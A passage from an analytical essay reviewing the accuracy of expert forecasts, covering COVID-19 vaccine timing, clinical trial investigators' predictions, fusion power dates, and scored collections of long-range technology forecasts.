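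McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, collected forecasts that summer from a different group, made up of 10 experts in fields such as virology and 11 people who ranked in the top 1% on Metaculus, a forecasting website with some 15,000 forecasters. At the end of June, the group's median date for approval of a vaccine in the US or the European Union was May 2021. A month later it was April. In August, the median date for emergency authorisation in the US was February 2021, and in September it was January 2021. The US regulator authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020.

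McAndrew and colleagues call the group's forecast of the approval date accurate. That description fits the September forecast, made less than three months before approval, but the June forecast was about five months too late when approval was less than six months away. The group's forecasts were further off on other questions. In June it gave only a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December, the day the makers of the first vaccine reported 95%. General forecasting skill didn't prevent the error, since the experts' pooled forecasts were better than those of the Metaculus forecasters on the two approval-date questions that could be scored.

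The same group's median forecast for when any treatment would show a survival benefit in a randomised trial was March 2021. A trial of dexamethasone, a steroid, met that test in a paper published on 17 July 2020. The trial's organisers had already announced the result in mid-June, so what looks like another large error towards "too late" may only mean that the forecasters missed the news or expected the question to require something else.

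Doctors outside the field also expected a COVID-19 vaccine to arrive later than it did. In a 2020 survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23% of physicians thought there would never be a useful vaccine, and 44% thought it would take at least another 12 months, which put it in 2021 or later. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) repeats a common estimate among specialists that a fast-tracked vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. If counted from the outbreak, even 12 months was slightly too long.

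### Why the vaccine forecasts were late

McAndrew and colleagues suggest that forecasters relied on the record of earlier vaccines, which had gone through the standard approval process. A vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. In 2020 developers had new technologies, such as messenger RNA, and large public and private investment. *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* reports that emergency reviews in the US and Europe took only 21 days on average, and that regulators accepted less evidence than they would for an ordinary approval.

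This explanation needs some care, because Kane's experts forecast about 15 months for a process that had historically taken 10 to 15 years. An outside view based on past vaccines would have been wrong by about a decade. The experts adjusted in the right direction, but their forecast was still a few months too long.

Part of the apparent error may also be luck. The experts put a 40% chance on the first large trial failing to show that its vaccine worked, which would have delayed a vaccine by months. A sensible best estimate should allow for that risk, so it will look too late if every step succeeds. The Metaculus group's 80% range for approval, given in June, ran from November 2020 to August 2022, which included the actual date. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 28 vaccine specialists' error, because they also gave a soonest date, and for people at highest risk that date was two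 months too late.

All these forecasters were predicting the same vaccines, so their shared error counts as one observation. A single bad trial result in the autumn of 2020 could have made all their forecasts too early.

Other people's forecasts were more accurate. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the specialists with about 2,000 members of the public. The median American expected a publicly available vaccine in August 2021 and the median Canadian in September, at least as early as the experts. US officials had spoken of early 2021, which was a few months too early but closer than the experts' date. The specialists were not generally more pessimistic than the public, though. Members of the public gave a 55% chance that the first large trial would fail, and a 59% chance that the first widely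 used vaccine would receive a serious safety warning, compared with the experts' 30%.

### What investigators expect of their own trials

Clinical trials provide many more events for scoring forecasts than vaccines do. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed principal investigators, the researchers in charge of a trial, soon after they registered one. Of the 4,443 investigators they contacted, 740 replied. Each gave the probability that the trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would close by the date in its registration.

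| Event | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

All three averages were too high, and the one for closing on time was by far the furthest off. The investigators' forecasts of on-time closing scored about twice as badly as answering 50% every time. Among several thousand similar trials on the same register, 27% closed on time. Someone who knew nothing about the individual trials and answered 27% for each would have scored 0.14.

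The investigators' forecasts of timing were clearly too early. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. The study doesn't show how late the trials were, so it can't be used to calculate a correction factor. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes an old joke among researchers, Muench's third law, that the number of patients promised for any study should be divided by at least ten. That correction would be too harsh for these investigators, since 43% of their trials recruited as many patients as planned.

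The investigators had some ability to predict which treatments would work. When one trial succeeded and another did not, the investigator on the successful trial had given the higher probability of success about 76% of the time. For predictions of whether a trial would close on time, the figure was 55%, barely above the 50% expected from chance.

The response rate was low, so these investigators may not be typical, and some may have stated more confidence than they felt because trial leaders are expected to sound hopeful. Benjamin and colleagues also suspect that successes are overrepresented among the trials with known results, which were those that finished and reported first. In that case, the investigators overestimated success by more than was measured.

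### Outside experts on other people's trials

It is less clear that experts overestimate the success of trials they are not running. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, asked 137 oncologists to forecast the results of cancer trials. Neither the individual forecasts nor the pooled ones reliably anticipated the outcomes. *Experts Struggle To Predict Trial Outcomes* (Clinical Research News, 2018) describes experts as tending to be too pessimistic about trials. It is a notice of a talk by Jonathan Kimmelman, the McGill bioethicist whose group ran most of these studies. A headline about early results is weak evidence, but it suggests an error in the opposite direction from the investigators'.

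We should partly expect poor forecasts here. Researchers are supposed to run a randomised trial only when the medical community doesn't know which treatment is better, so trials with easily predicted results shouldn't take place. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* cites several analyses of cancer trials in which new treatments were worse than existing ones about as often as they were better. Even so, in *Predicting Clinical Trial Results*, Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five of their studies and concluded that expert forecasts often contain some information about which trials will succeed, especially when averaged.

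### Urgency, money and how far the work has got

Medical forecasts have erred in both directions. Most of laboratory scientists' promises failed to come true within twenty years, and clinical trials took longer than their investigators expected, but COVID-19 vaccines arrived sooner than experts predicted in 2020. Experts don't always underrate how quickly science moves when money and urgency are great. They did with the COVID-19 vaccines, but AIDS was an emergency too, and governments and companies have spent decades and a great deal of money looking for an HIV vaccine without finding one.

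The state of the science at the time of each forecast better distinguishes those two cases. In June 2020, three COVID-19 vaccines were already in the last stage of testing before approval, and eight more were one stage behind. In April 1984, scientists had just identified HIV. But having a treatment ready to test isn't enough to make forecasters predict too late a date, since the trial investigators also had one and most of their trials still took longer than they forecast.

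Perhaps experts' forecasts are too late only when a treatment is well into testing and the world urgently wants it. The evidence for this comes from one pandemic, and anyone who proposes the rule now already knows how the vaccines turned out.

Personal stake is another possible explanation. The investigators were forecasting their own projects, while most of the vaccine experts were presumably forecasting other people's. Doos and colleagues cite an analysis of two large technology Delphi exercises, in Germany and Austria, in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves a little lower. That analysis did not compare the forecasts with outcomes. However, Benjamin and colleagues describe a study of neurology trials in which researchers working on the trials were no more hopeful about the treatments than independent experts.

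## Fusion power

Fusion researchers are the usual example of experts who expect a technology too soon. They have been forecasting fusion power since the 1950s and it has still not arrived, whereas clinical trial investigators can check their forecasts within a few years.

Fusion releases energy by joining two light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must get so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most researchers hold the plasma in place with magnets, often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others crush a tiny pellet of fuel with lasers.

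A forecast of "fusion" can refer to any of several milestones, which may be decades apart. An experiment achieves scientific gain when the fuel releases more energy than the lasers or heaters put into it. This comparison excludes the electricity that the equipment wastes. A demonstration plant has to make up for those losses and still send power to the grid, though it may lose money. A commercial plant has to sell electricity at a competitive price. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, achieved scientific gain in December 2022. Nobody has yet built a demonstration or commercial plant.

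### How far away researchers say it is

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, tested the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. They searched for texts with phrases such as "years away" and kept 45, published between 1986 and 2022. From each text they took the number of years until fusion, using the midpoint if it gave a range. They also recorded whether the number referred to a demonstration plant or a commercial plant, judging from the context if the text did not specify. They fitted straight lines and curves to the numbers.

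Their main figures match the curve for demonstration plants. The table adds the date each figure implies, counting back from the paper's publication in 2023.

| Year | Stated distance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

Over thirty years, the estimated time until fusion power fell by only 1.5 years, so the expected date moved 28.5 years later. All of that shift came in the first two decades. Between 2013 and 2023 the estimated time fell by ten years, so the expected date did not change. The 1993 estimate is already at least 14 years too early, and the other three cannot be judged yet.

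Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress towards fusion is accelerating. The joke is wrong in the narrow sense that the number has changed. But a falling number doesn't mean that fusion is arriving on time, because it has to fall by ten years every decade just to keep the expected date still. The straight lines fall by 2.5 years a decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones, so the expected dates were receding by 7.5 and 5.7 years a decade. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the next sentence and the table have them the right way round.)

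Even those gentle slopes could be due to chance. If the stated distance had no trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five for demonstration plants (p = 0.21) and one in six for commercial plants (p = 0.17).

The curves fit better, and both are statistically significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004). They peak at 29 years in 2006 for demonstration plants and 53 years in 2001 for commercial plants, and then fall. This is some evidence that researchers became more pessimistic in the 1990s and more hopeful in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence for the individual figures. Only one of the 23 estimates for a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so the figure of 19.3 years for 1993 depends heavily on that estimate and on the shape of the curve. The estimate comes from a 1989 text, and its wording, that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away", sounds like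 a memory of an earlier hope.

Of the 26 estimates for a commercial plant, 11 are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, rather than real forecasts. Takeda and colleagues included quotations, presuming that an author who repeats a number shares the expectation. One estimate comes from a 2011 book that mentions the idea that fusion is always fifty years away in order to dispel it, but the paper counts this as a forecast of fifty years. The search was also more likely to find such remarks because its phrases included "always years". Without the jokes, a straight line through the other 15 estimates still falls by about six years a decade, though the trend is still not statistically significant.

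Other entries are doubtful for different reasons. One lists 2035 as the date of a demonstration plant, but that was a date for the first burning plasma (a plasma that its own fusion reactions keep hot). Two more come from the 2005 and 2012 editions of the same book, which both put electricity on the grid "within 30 years", so the forecast stayed 30 years away, as in the joke.

Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that such statements often reflect opinion rather than scientific assessment. Takeda co-founded a fusion engineering company, so he has a stake in the answer. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’*, from May 2026, he repeats that scientists now believe fusion is 17.8 years away, which would be 2044 if counted from 2026.

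### Forecasts that named a date

Some forecasters named a date and a milestone, which makes their forecasts easier to score. In February 1968 David Rose of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years, and that it might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast. By his estimate, if development had begun in 1973, fusion would have reached the grid between 1993 and 2003.

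Eight years later, the US government's energy research agency, ERDA, made a much more detailed forecast. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gives five scenarios with different levels of funding, because others would set the programme's budget.

| Scenario | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
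| II. Moderate expansion | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Except in the fastest scenario, building the plant earlier would not have cost more in total, but the government would have had to spend the money sooner. The dates also depended on good experimental results. In the reference case, a decision in 1979 to wait for more evidence before choosing the next machine could have delayed the plant until 2004.

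The U.S. Congress adopted similar dates in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*. It aimed to have a magnetic device with a burning plasma for testing components by 1990 and to operate a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Such goals are not quite forecasts, since politicians may set them to get a programme moving. The energy department had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today. The turn-of-the-century goal was still in the *2024 U.S. Code*.

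These dates don't fit the joke, because from 1968 to 1980 the expected date stayed at around 2000 and the expected wait shrank from roughly thirty years to twenty. The forecasts were not independent, since Rose was among the people ERDA consulted. Although the date held steady, it was at least a quarter of a century too early. So the steady date of 2041 in Takeda's figures for 2013 and 2023 is only weak evidence that researchers now have it right.

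In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), who has spent sixty years in plasma physics, remembers a different pattern, in which the expected wait for a reactor grew as research went on. When the research programmes were ten years old, a reactor was expected in ten years, and when they were thirty years old, it was expected in thirty. By 2022 he thought a commercially viable reactor could be more than fifty years away. The dated forecasts fit this pattern only loosely, since Rose expected a longer wait in 1968 than Congress did in 1980. Turchi suggests that enthusiasm drives forecasts more than facts do until a technology is past its exploratory stage. He adds that people once made the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

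### Forecasts for individual machines

Forecasts for single machines cover shorter periods, and the outcomes of some are now known. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981. According to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, it operated from 1982, so the forecast was only about a year too early.

The forecasts for NIF were much worse. Its builders planned to open it in 2003 for about $1 billion, but it opened late and cost at least $4 billion. They first aimed to achieve ignition, a self-sustaining fusion reaction, in 2010, then moved the target to 2012. If the result of December 2022 counts as ignition, the first target was 12 years too early and the second 10. Experts cited in heise online's *Nuclear fusion* say that NIF first passed a related threshold, the Lawson criterion, in 2021, which would make each error a year smaller.

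NIF's sceptics erred in the other direction. Fumento quotes a 2016 US energy department report that questioned whether, and not just when, NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration. He also says that Stephen Bodner, a retired fusion physicist, predicted in 1995 that ignition would not occur. By May 2026 NIF had achieved ignition at least ten times, according to Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at the laboratory that runs NIF.

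ITER, an experimental tokamak, has the longest series of published dates. China, Europe, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together in France. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, ITER's managers first expected its first plasma in 2016. They moved the date to 2019 in 2011, to 2020 in 2012, and to 2025 in 2016. In 2024 they announced that operation would begin in 2034.

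The last of these changes is less of a delay than it looks, because the first plasma in the 2016 schedule would have been a brief, largely symbolic test of an incomplete machine, whereas the machine that starts in 2034 should be ready for more than two years of research. ITER says the schedules can't be directly compared for this reason (World Nuclear News, *ITER's proposed new timeline*). Later milestones are easier to compare. ITER (2024) moved full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036, and the start of operation with deuterium and tritium from 2035 to 2039. In 2016, operation with deuterium and tritium was forecast to be 19 years away. If the new schedule holds, it will have taken 23 years, a correction factor of 1.2.

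An official schedule may not be anyone's actual forecast. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, told reporters in 2024 that it had been clear since 2020 that the 2025 date was no longer achievable. ITER's council had no replacement to consider until 2024, so anyone who took the official date as the managers' best guess during those four years would have been misled.

Companies have missed dates too. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin announced plans to build a test version of a compact fusion reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and a working device within another five. Fumento reports that by 2017 the project had got little further than a confinement experiment.

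The table collects the main forecasts, with errors measured from the latest date if a forecaster gave a range.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date forecast | Timing error by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, 1968 | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | At least +23 years |
| ERDA's reference case, 1976 | Demonstration plant | 1998 | At least +28 years |
| US fusion act, 1980 | Burning plasma in a magnetic device | 1990 | At least +36 years |
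| US fusion act, 1980 | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | At least +26 years |
| ITER, before 2011 | First plasma | 2016 | At least +10 years |
| NIF's first target | Ignition | 2010 | +12 years |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | Working reactor | 2024 | At least +2 years |

All seven forecasts were too early, and the events predicted in six of them still haven't happened, so those errors will grow. In 1976 the reference case put a demonstration plant 22 years away, and fifty years have now passed without one. The correction factor for that forecast is at least 2.3, and would reach 2.7 if a plant opened in 2035 or 3.4 if one opened in 2050. The seven forecasts are far from independent tests, because they all concern one technology and four of them depend largely on the same missing step, building a magnetic machine that sustains a burning plasma.

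### The money that never came

Many fusion researchers reply that governments never paid for the programme that the forecasters had in mind. Carlos Paz-Soldan, a fusion physicist at Columbia University, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the energy crisis of the 1970s increased funding sharply, but that budgets collapsed when energy prices fell in the late 1980s. Paz-Soldan argues that the programme then stagnated for twenty years because nobody was investing enough to solve all the problems. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, told Gizmodo that many of his colleagues moved to other fields when money was short and never came back, and that fusion research lost much of its practical experience as a result.

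The forecasters stated this condition at the time. ERDA's reference case assumed that annual spending would more than double in five years, from $304 million in 1977 to $755 million in 1982 (in 1978 dollars). The planners warned that at the slowest pace a practical system might never exist. The U.S. Congress declared in 1980 that money, not technical barriers, was limiting progress, and that an accelerated programme would need twice the funding within seven years. If the government in effect chose something closer to ERDA's slowest scenario, the absence of a plant in 1998 is weak evidence about whether the planners understood the physics.

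Funding may also explain part of the rise and fall in Takeda's figures. Researchers predicted the longest waits for fusion in the 2000s, after years of low budgets, and shorter ones once private investors had arrived. But the estimates for a commercial plant began to fall before then, and Takeda and colleagues attribute that drop to successful experiments in the late 1990s.

The funding argument is a better defence of the physicists' technical judgment than of the forecasts. A utility that wanted to know in 1976 whether it could buy a fusion plant in 2000 needed a forecast of the budget as well as of the physics. ERDA didn't try to predict the budget, but it chose an aggressive scenario as its reference case. Rose attached no funding condition to his forecast, at least in the lines that Temming reprints. The plant did not arrive with the money the programme received, and nobody can now test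 the conditional forecast that it would have arrived with full funding.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the delays at NIF and ITER either. NIF cost about four times its original budget and still missed its first ignition target by 12 years. ITER's estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to around €15 billion in 2010, but its partners kept building. Physics World attributes the latest delay to causes such as cracked cooling pipes, pandemic disruption, and a halt to assembly while the French nuclear regulator considered the radiation shielding. In 2014 an independent report said the project was in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul.

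A defender of the funding argument could answer that these projects were late partly because there were so few of them. In ERDA's faster scenarios, engineers would have worked on many problems at once and built new machines before resolving every question about the earlier ones, so a cracked pipe in one machine would have mattered less. This is plausible, but ERDA warned that a faster programme could carry more risk, and said it could not work out whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

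Some of the remaining problems would have been hard on any budget. In Gizmodo, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory names materials as the biggest obstacle, because parts of a reactor must survive extreme heat and radiation for years. A plant must also make and recycle its own tritium at rates that nobody has demonstrated. NIF fires its lasers one to three times a day, while a laser-driven power plant would need to fire about ten times a second. The planners of 1976 listed both materials and tritium processing among the things to develop, and still thought that 1998 was achievable.

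Robert Hirsch, who had started work on the 1976 plan, later said that tokamaks, the plan's preferred design, would "almost certainly be a commercial failure" (quoted in Fumento 2015). He still hoped that people designing other kinds of reactor could learn from them.

Forecasts that assume full funding tend to give dates that are too early, because planners who assume a generous budget often receive less and rarely receive more. COVID-19 vaccine developers had an unusually large amount of money, and their vaccines arrived sooner than experts forecast. Neither the fusion case nor the vaccine case shows how well experts forecast funding, which for fusion depended on oil prices and politics.

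### Target dates in late 2026

Private investors now provide much of the money that researchers used to seek from governments. The largest fusion company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, has raised $4 billion, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. That is about 30% of the industry's total, so the total must be around $13 billion. Adjusted for inflation, this is still far less than ERDA's $15 billion, because prices have risen roughly fivefold since 1978.

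Jones (2025), in *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey*, describes a survey of 53 fusion companies by their trade association. More than half expected to be supplying electricity to the grid in the early 2030s, and more than three in four before 2040. Only one expected to do so after 2045. A 2024 survey of 45 companies found similar dates.

Some target dates have already slipped. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC, which it hopes will achieve scientific gain, and plans to follow it with a power plant in Virginia. In November 2025 All-In Predictions (2025), an automated website that checks podcasters' forecasts, said SPARC was expected to produce its first plasma around 2026. In July 2026 the company said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no new date. By the end of September its chief science officer expected to switch SPARC on in 2027, according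 to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). Despite this delay of about a year, the forecast for the Virginia plant, which depends on SPARC, remained the early 2030s.

Another American company, Helion, has agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from a plant due in 2028. According to a vendor's blog, Sparkco, Helion had aimed to demonstrate net electricity in 2024. In February 2026 it announced measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium at 150 million degrees, which is well short of net electricity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* reports the result as a first for a private company.

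Chinese officials want an industrial fusion prototype by 2035, and the British government plans to complete a fusion plant that generates electricity by 2040. In 2024 Jean Paul Allain, the head of the US energy department's fusion programme, told senators that pilot plants were possible in the 2030s and that some approaches could produce one sooner. AIP's *After Latest ITER Delay, Senators Quiz Fusion Experts over Commercial Reactor Timelines* describes the senators as doubtful.

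ITER has kept to its 2024 schedule so far. In July 2026 its engineers installed the sixth of the nine sections that form the ring, almost half a year early, according to 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. They now hope to install the last one in mid-2027 instead of December 2027. Research is still scheduled to start in 2034, and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039.

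Experts outside the companies tend to expect a longer wait. Those cited by heise online in 2024 thought the first power plant was at least twenty years away, in the mid-2040s or later. They said a European demonstration plant might supply the grid in 2050, the same date European planners had given in 2012. Ma would say only "a decade or five". Paz-Soldan sees a credible path to pilot plants on a "decadal timescale", but says this is not a promise of fusion in exactly ten years.

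These experts' dates are ten years or more later than the companies'. Companies have a reason to give early dates because they need investors, but they may also know things about their own designs that outsiders don't. If the earlier delays were mainly due to a lack of money, the best-funded companies should come much closer to meeting their dates than the government programmes did. SPARC's planned start in 2027 and Helion's planned plant in 2028 are among the first company targets that can be checked.

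## Broad collections of technology forecasts

Fusion and the COVID-19 vaccines are poor tests of technology forecasts in general, because people who cite them already know that fusion is late and that the vaccines arrived sooner than forecast. A fairer test checks every forecast in a long list covering many technologies, including the forecasts that nobody remembers. Researchers have done this for several collections and report success rates from 14% to 76%.

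### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Once the century was over, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities judge the list, and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*

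Muehlhauser (2017) describes the scoring, in which the experts independently marked each forecast from 1 to 5. A mark of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, and 3 one that had not come true yet, while 4 and 5 were for wrong or absurd predictions. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The best marks went to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. The worst went to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

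The pass mark was strict. If seven experts agreed that an innovation had arrived and gave it a 2, but the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. A correct but unremarkable forecast passed only if the panel was unanimous, and the experts differed widely on how many innovations had arrived. More than 45% of the forecasts might have passed under a simple majority vote. Albright nonetheless concluded that at least 55% of the innovations did not occur in the twentieth century.

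All 100 forecasts had the same deadline, so any innovation that missed it was forecast too early. Whether 55 such misses amount to a directional error depends on how many Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, but Muehlhauser notes that this could mean only that each innovation had a good chance. But the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list more than 83%.

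On that reading, Kahn and Wiener's estimate of the share of innovations that would arrive was at least 38 percentage points too high. This is the clearest directional error in any of these collections, because the forecasters gave at least a rough probability to compare with the outcome. But all 100 forecasts come from a single book, and its authors' enthusiasms may have affected many of them at once.

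### Dates and deadlines

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) evaluated about 300 forecasts from many forecasters, each giving a year for some event. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the actual date by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38–39% succeeded, compared with 14% of those about 11 to 20 years ahead. They excluded the few forecasts that looked further ahead.

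The longer forecasts failed more often even though the allowed error grew in proportion to the horizon. A five-year forecast could miss by a year and a half and still succeed, while a twenty-year forecast could miss by six years. Either the errors grew faster than the horizon, or more of the predicted events never happened. The same research group, which was working for the US defence department, later expanded the collection to 1,055 verified forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group again found that shorter forecasts were more accurate.

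Kott and Perconti, who were senior officials at the US Army's research laboratory, obtained a much higher success rate. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, a magazine article and a study by Army officers. Ten Army scientists, each with 20 to 30 years' experience, scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each forecast. A technology counted as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti still cite this result in support of long-range forecasting, and *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) recommends such forecasts to NATO's research planners.

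The best result comes from William Halal's TechCast, a project that checked its own forecasts. TechCast asks experts to estimate when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and was one of three forecasting systems reviewed in the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). Kott and Perconti cite Halal's 2013 report of an average error of +3/−1 years at a ten-year horizon. If the plus sign means that the technology came later than forecast, the forecasts tended to be too early. A typical TechCast forecast would pass Fye and colleagues' test, which most ten-year forecasts failed. However, the project apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether a technology had reached 30% adoption, so the scoring may have been generous.

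| Collection | Forecasts | Horizon | Judges | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, scored by Albright | 100 | 33 years | Eight outside experts | Average mark of 2 or lower for arrival by 2000 | About 45% passed |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 20 years | The researchers | Arrival within 30% of the horizon around the stated year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
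| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 years | Ten Army scientists | Existence by 2020, with partial credit | Average score 0.76 |
| Halal's TechCast | Not given | Ten years | The project itself | Years between forecast and 30% adoption | +3/−1 years |

Fye and colleagues' figure of 14% and Kott and Perconti's figure of 76% both describe technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, but they come from different tests. Fye and colleagues tested whether the date was roughly right, while Kott and Perconti tested whether the technology existed by a deadline. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would pass the first test if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016, and the second if it arrived by 2010.

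| Technology arrives | Timing error | Date test | Deadline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −9 years | Fails | Passes |
| 2008 | −2 years | Passes | Passes |
| 2014 | +4 years | Passes | Fails |
| 2025 | +15 years | Fails | Fails |

The difference between the tests probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the same forecasts scored 14% on the date test and 76% on the deadline test, at least 62% of the technologies would have arrived before the date window opened. Most of the predicted dates would have been much too late, and Fye and colleagues found no such tendency. The two studies used different forecasts, and Kott and Perconti also set a low bar for counting a technology as existing. An experimental system in one country could pass, though it may come many years before general use, and a technology that someone already had in the 1990s would pass automatically.

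### What a deadline test misses

A deadline test counts a forecast as wrong only if the technology arrives after the predicted date, so the technology in the example above that arrived nine years early counts as a success. Almost every failure in Kott and Perconti's collection is therefore a forecast that predicted too early a date, and this would be true even if the average forecast had been much too late.

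The exceptions are five negative forecasts, which could fail if a technology arrived. One was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. It contradicted another forecast on the same list, that a laser on a combat aircraft would be able to destroy enemy aircraft.

The score of 0.76 also can't be compared with the forecasters' own confidence, because Kott and Perconti removed caveats from the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, they changed this to say that it would be available. A forecaster who gave such technologies a 50% chance would have been too pessimistic if three-quarters of them arrived on time, but the study would show only that a quarter were late.

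None of the four collections counts technologies that nobody predicted, which is a bigger omission. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this omission and call it perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the vagueness of the forecasts. If a forecaster leaves a technology off a list for 2020 and it exists by then, the error resembles a forecast that was too late. The collections can therefore show that experts expected particular technologies too early, but not that experts expect technology in general too early.

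### Errors in both directions

Researchers who record when each event happened can measure both overestimates and underestimates of the time it would take. Fye and colleagues found that the two were equally likely. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, found the same for forecasts at least ten years ahead. These forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and covered subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology.

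Mullins also used the 30% rule but found a much higher success rate for long-range forecasts than Fye and colleagues did. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded, and the rate was nearly the same at ten years, at 11 to 20 years, and beyond 20 years. Among technology forecasts alone, 37% succeeded. The success rate of long-range technology forecasts can therefore differ by a factor of more than two under nearly the same rule, depending on which documents researchers choose.

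The next table gives Mullins's timing errors by forecasting method for the five larger groups. It excludes 12 forecasts with extreme errors, which Mullins removed before the analysis. "Gaming and scenarios" means working through imagined futures.

| Method | Forecasts | Events that had happened | Average timing error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 | −6.3 years | −6 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 64 | −0.8 | 0 |
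| Models | 107 | 63 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Numerical trends | 78 | 52 | +0.6 | +1.75 |

Across all methods, including two small groups not shown, the average error was about −1 year, meaning the forecasts were slightly too late. But Mullins could calculate an error only for the 236 out of 423 events that had happened. Leaving out the rest is the mistake that made late forecasts look unbiased in the invented example of five technologies.

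Leaving out events that haven't happened can reverse the apparent direction of the error, as the forecasts based on expert opinion show. All but one of these came from a 1964 report by RAND, an early use of the Delphi method. The 19 events that had happened came about six years before their forecast dates on average, which alone would suggest that experts expect technology too late. But the other 39 events had not happened by 2018. No forecast in the study looked more than 36 years ahead, so those from 1964 were for 2000 at the latest, and any event still missing in 2018 was at least 18 years late. Including all 39 at roughly that minimum moves the average from about six years before the forecast date to about ten years after it.

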